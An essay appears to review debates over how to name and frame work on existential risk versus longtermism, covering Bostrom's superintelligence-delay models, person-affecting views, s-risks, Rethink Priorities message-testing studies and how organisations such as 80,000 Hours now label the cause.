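In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in these models. He expects that most would not accept even a 1% risk and would think it crazy to ask. An advocate of speed could reply that people are confused about what they want, but Häggström points out that this is paternalism.

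There may also be safer ways to keep present people alive. Critics asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance of an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence, or considered preserving people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them. He replied that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but that longevity research had been slow and hardly anyone signed up for preservation. According to the paper, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them no more than a delay of under ten years does now. The best delay for present people therefore depends partly on how likely such a breakthrough is, which Bostrom doesn't estimate.

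### Catastrophes with survivors

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A reader asked him to compare a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Both have the same effect on average life expectancy, but the reader thought almost anyone would find the second monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead.

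That fairly answers the charge that he was defending mass killing. But the comparison shows how the two views can disagree about disasters in general. Someone who cares even slightly about later generations has a reason to prefer the second launch, because the survivors could have descendants.

The same disagreement affects how people should divide their effort between dangers. Suppose one pandemic has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity, and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The first would kill 400 million present people in expectation and the second 80 million, so someone who counts only present people should worry more about the first. A longtermist who expects civilization to recover from losing half its people might worry more about the second.

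Much then depends on how likely civilization is to recover, and a longtermist may want to spend money to improve its chances. A refuge that kept 10,000 people alive through a global disaster would save about one in 800,000 of those alive today, which is a poor return if the refuge is expensive. It would be worth far more if those people could eventually rebuild civilization. Present people also have some stake in recovery, since a global catastrophe would wipe out the survivors' progress on health and poverty, as a commenter on *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* noted. Work on emergency food supplies helps both present and future people, because it would keep many people alive after a failed harvest and make a collapse less likely.

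### Suffering and the values of a surviving civilization

Not everyone who counts future lives puts preventing extinction first. In a 2020 comment on Kristoffersson's post, MichaelStJules brought up asymmetric person-affecting views, on which creating a miserable person is bad for that person, but failing to create a happy one is bad for nobody. Pummer defends such a view in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*. Unlike a drowning stranger you fail to rescue, a happy person you fail to create never exists to have a complaint against you.

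MichaelStJules wrote that on an asymmetric view, reducing extinction risk would probably not be a priority and could even be bad. This is presumably because a surviving humanity would create people who suffer as well as people who flourish. Reducing s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, could be a priority instead. The two kinds of work overlap in AI safety and in efforts to prevent conflict, but someone who fears s-risks more than extinction might choose AI research that makes the worst outcomes less likely, even if it did little for humanity's chances of survival.

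In Bostrom's 2026 models, launching superintelligence either kills everyone or gives them long lives. One critic objected that a near miss could instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. That would matter to present people too, so a chance of it would lower the risk of failure they should accept.

Longtermists also disagree about how much of their effort should go to preventing catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objects that the size of the future makes all ways of improving humanity's long-term potential important, and that preventing existential risk is only one of them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The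 case for strong longtermism*, likewise treat choosing between lasting futures as a separate task from preventing extinction.

A civilization could survive for a million years and treat animals or digital minds cruelly throughout. For a longtermist, preventing this could matter as much as survival. Somebody who counts only people now alive would ordinarily have little reason to spend money on it if the cruelty began after those people had died. But if superintelligence did let them live for 1,400 years, they would spend a long time living under that civilization's values themselves. Even longtermists have not settled how often considerations about the far future should change a decision. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that the standard arguments do not establish that the far future determines the value of people's options in nearly every choice, and they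 reach no firm conclusion about whether it does.

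## The dispute over the name of the work

Kristoffersson had more success criticising the name "far future" than finding a better one. He suggested "future-oriented" work, since present people, their grandchildren and people living in a million years all have a stake in the future. MichaelStJules replied that almost all work is future-oriented.

The joke makes a fair point, because a name has to distinguish the work from other work, and a malaria net also protects someone in the future. Kristoffersson answered that people don't usually stress the future when they talk about other causes, and suggested "full future" to cover both the near and the long term. MichaelStJules preferred "long-term future", which allows for earlier benefits, whereas "far future" suggests that nobody will see any until much later. Kristoffersson thought "long term" already had too many meanings, and in the post he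 had complained that people often use it to mean "far future".

Kristoffersson and MichaelStJules came closest to agreeing on "existential risk", which describes the danger without specifying when it would occur. Kristoffersson found "existential risk reduction" a mouthful, so MichaelStJules suggested "x-risk" and dropping "reduction", since people who say they work on global poverty don't have to add that they are against it. Kristoffersson agreed that "I work with x-risk" sounded natural, but he found "the cause of x-risk" clumsy and the term a bit negative. MichaelStJules added that people might take "x-risk" to mean only extinction, though writers could prevent this by spelling out the term at first use.

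Kristoffersson also said he was working on another article, which would offer a new term. He may have published it within weeks. In a reply from early 2020, he defended a post that seems to have defined the cause by the technological transformation. A commenter, Tobias, had objected that the transformation did not belong in the definition because some people in the field would rather work on international cooperation, political reform or widening the circle of beings that people care about. Kristoffersson conceded that some of them did not even think a transformation likely. He said he had meant to describe what a large majority believed, and that he might be wrong about the size of that majority. That is a weak basis for a name, since it leaves out anyone who rejects the majority's forecast.

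If he did coin a term, he soon stopped using it. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 6 February 2020) proposed a way to chart how close the world is to lasting safety and to existential catastrophe. It used "x-risk" throughout and gave the cause no new name. Kristoffersson has since described his organisation as "an x-risk research and impact organization", and Convergence Analysis's Forum profile gives its aim as "minimizing the existential risk from AI". He now seems fairly relaxed about vocabulary. When hiring, he cares more about whether applicants understand the ideas than about which words they use, and he thinks people enjoy specialised language partly because it shows that they belong to the group.

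### Leaving out the philosophy

On 1 January 2022, a Forum commenter cited the 2020 post while asking for existential risk to be a cause in its own right, because they thought the word "longtermism" suggests that there is plenty of time. Kristoffersson instead suspected that talk of the far future makes people doubt they can affect it.

Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety and did not consider himself a longtermist, proposed a simpler introduction later that year. He thought newcomers needed to accept only that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime, or that engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. (His own estimate for AI was probably 10% to 20%.) He argued that these claims already sound strange to newcomers, and that each further claim about the moral standing of future people risks losing them. The phrase "in my lifetime" serves the same purpose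 as Kristoffersson's 50 years, but readers can apply it without knowing any forecasts.

One commenter on Nanda's pitch pointed out that a 1% risk is a reason to act only if somebody has a good plan for lowering it, and that many people in the field think careless work could make things worse. The commenter also doubted that the pitch would persuade anyone already working on another large and neglected problem, such as factory farming. Nanda himself saw a danger in recruiting people to a conclusion without teaching them how others had reached it. He thought a movement that had formed around global poverty in the same way might never have taken up existential risk.

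Scott Alexander made a similar case for general audiences. He thought that equal concern for future people might be correct, and that one might eventually persuade others of it, but that arguing for it was an inefficient way to make people worry about something that could soon kill them and everyone they know.

The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* came out that year, replied that both ideas deserved promotion, since different people respond to different arguments and it is hard to guess which will catch on. His other reason was that, even if people who care only about the near term currently favour the same work as longtermists, new evidence or more money in the field could end that agreement. A movement that had taught its members only about existential risk might then pursue the wrong things. He preferred to promote what its members fundamentally cared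 about, or a weaker version of it, and for him that was the claim that the long-run future is *a* key priority, though not necessarily the most important one.

A psychology professor in the same discussion agreed that existential risk gets more attention, but worried that constant exposure to it leads to burnout and fatalism among people who are already convinced. The professor thought longtermism at least gives them a future to look forward to. The professor also suspected that many members of the public would respond better to hopeful visions than to alarm, and said that somebody should test this.

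### Two meanings, and a question of honesty

Eli Lifland thought that much of the confusion came from using "longtermism" for two things. It can mean trying to influence events that are themselves far off, such as the politics of the 23rd century. It can also mean caring about the distant effects of events that may be close, such as an AI takeover in 10 or 20 years. In his view, longtermists mostly mean the second, but the word brings the first to mind. This is why it sounds odd when a "longtermist" dismisses climate damage a century from now on the grounds that AGI is coming soon. The word also invites the objection that nobody can predict events so far ahead, even though the event the work is meant to prevent may be a decade away.

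The distinction makes Kristoffersson's complaint more precise. His post shows that the events may happen soon, which is a good reason to stop calling them far-future events. But it doesn't show that the main reason for preventing them also concerns the near future, and for many of the people he was addressing, that reason concerned the far future.

Lifland's cost estimates suggested that strongly prioritizing existential risk over other causes requires caring about future people. If so, a pitch that leaves them out may misstate why the speaker holds the view. Alexander doubted that the estimates mattered much, because ordinary people choosing between preventing their families' deaths and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a cost-effectiveness model. His own longtermism was essentially a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths.

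Lifland answered that leaving future people out still felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent". He thought this mattered most for people who might make a career of the work, since they ought to have coherent reasons for it. He was less sure about donors, and less sure still about policymakers. He said including Alexander's feeling about extinction would make the pitch less dishonest, but Alexander's original essay had left it out.

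The objection is a good one when the listener is choosing between causes. It is much weaker when an official is deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, because protecting current citizens may be reason enough for the rule, even if the speaker has another reason. A commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested a workable compromise of opening with the possibility of a catastrophe soon and bringing in future generations a few steps later. Lifland gave much the same advice. He would introduce the risks before the word "longtermism", say that many of them are fairly near, and then explain that they deserve such priority partly because of the long future humanity could have if it avoids them.

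"Full future", for all its awkwardness, doesn't have the honesty problem, since it covers both groups of people.

### How the words go over with the public

Most of this argument took place without much data. MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities in which educated members of the public reacted similarly to longtermism and existential risk. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had both done better than "existential risk" as names for a kind of risk. One reader could not find the results on the organisation's website, and thought that the best-performing messages MacAskill quoted were mostly about risk anyway.

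In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. The most relevant study divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group rated terms such as "longtermism" and "existential risk reduction" with no explanation, another rated descriptions without the terms, and the third rated terms and descriptions together. Everyone used a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Longtermism did badly in all three groups. More people picked it as their least favourite than any other item, and fewer picked it as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout.

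In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults saw both names and descriptions. On average, they rated AI safety 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. They therefore liked longtermism slightly on average, but Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety higher than longtermism. Longtermism also came last when respondents said which topic they would most like to learn about.

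In the remaining study, about 1,400 American adults rated short descriptions of causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial version. The controversial description of pandemic work mentioned "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it about as much as the moderate one. COVID-19 may have made such talk sound less alarmist, so this result is weak evidence of how people would react to the same words about AI.

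These results are awkward for MacAskill because respondents saw a description of the weaker version of longtermism he recommends, which makes the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". They do not settle whether Kristoffersson was right about "far future", because none of the studies tested that phrase or asked whether people felt able to affect distant events. The description did say that the future in question was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", which Rethink Priorities listed as one possible reason for the low scores. But it was also more abstract than the description of global catastrophic risk reduction, which named threats such as pandemics and nuclear war, and people may dislike an "ism". The earlier success of "long-term risk" suggests that a reference to time is not enough to put people off. To test Kristoffersson's claim directly, researchers could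 give everyone the same description of AI safety work, call it "far future" work for half of them and "existential risk" work for the rest, and ask how likely they think it is to succeed.

The pilots were too small to detect modest differences, and because each person rated several items, the scores partly reflect comparisons that nobody would make when coming across a single name. The pilots still give a reason to distrust confident guesses about wording, including Kristoffersson's. Rethink Priorities opened prediction markets on six of the comparisons before releasing the results, and the markets favoured the wrong answer in four. The markets correctly predicted that Americans would prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

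People can also dislike a word and still be moved by the argument behind it. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) reported three preregistered studies in which exposure to longtermist arguments had the effects named in their title, *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*. An earlier survey, *The long term future*, also found favourable views of longtermism's core ideas, but its respondents had just read two articles in favour of them. One critic noted that the survey needed a control group that read nothing.

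*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, reports the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that "existential risk" will rouse the public. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Alexander could still be right that existential risk is easier to persuade people with than longtermism, since the test did not compare the two. But a danger can be close in time and still feel remote, so stressing that the danger is near may not help as much as Kristoffersson hoped. Lifland's honesty objection would also apply more strongly to campaigners who worry mainly about extinction but switch to talking about jobs because that message works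 better.

### What organisations call it now

Several organisations had dropped "longtermism" from their labels before these studies came out. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noted a general shift towards "global catastrophic risks" over the previous six months. Open Philanthropy, for example, had renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building". Barnes was mildly against the change. He thought it might attract more resources to the risks, but weaken clear thinking in the community and longtermist work that isn't about catastrophes.

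Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had changed the name of a cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". One of its researchers told Barnes that the organisation wanted a category that included existential risk and that donors could support for various reasons. The researcher said public relations was not the motive. The new name is close to what Kristoffersson wanted, and it doesn't refer to a period of time. Its disadvantage for a longtermist is that it groups a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity with one that ends it.

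By 2025, some of the most prominent labels referred to AI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) called the work "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". The organisation still said its purpose was to do the most good for others "over the long term", but the name of the work no longer mentioned the long term. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged the movement to take on "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well", including subjects beyond traditional AI safety, such as the welfare of AI systems and their powers of persuasion.

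A "transition" to AGI is much like Kristoffersson's "technological transformation", though the progress of AI is enough to explain the similarity. The term has the drawback that Tobias pointed out in 2020, because it leaves out people whose main concern lies elsewhere. 80,000 Hours openly accepts this drawback. It still plans to advise on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI, and would like someone else to start a careers service for the rest of biosecurity and for nuclear security.
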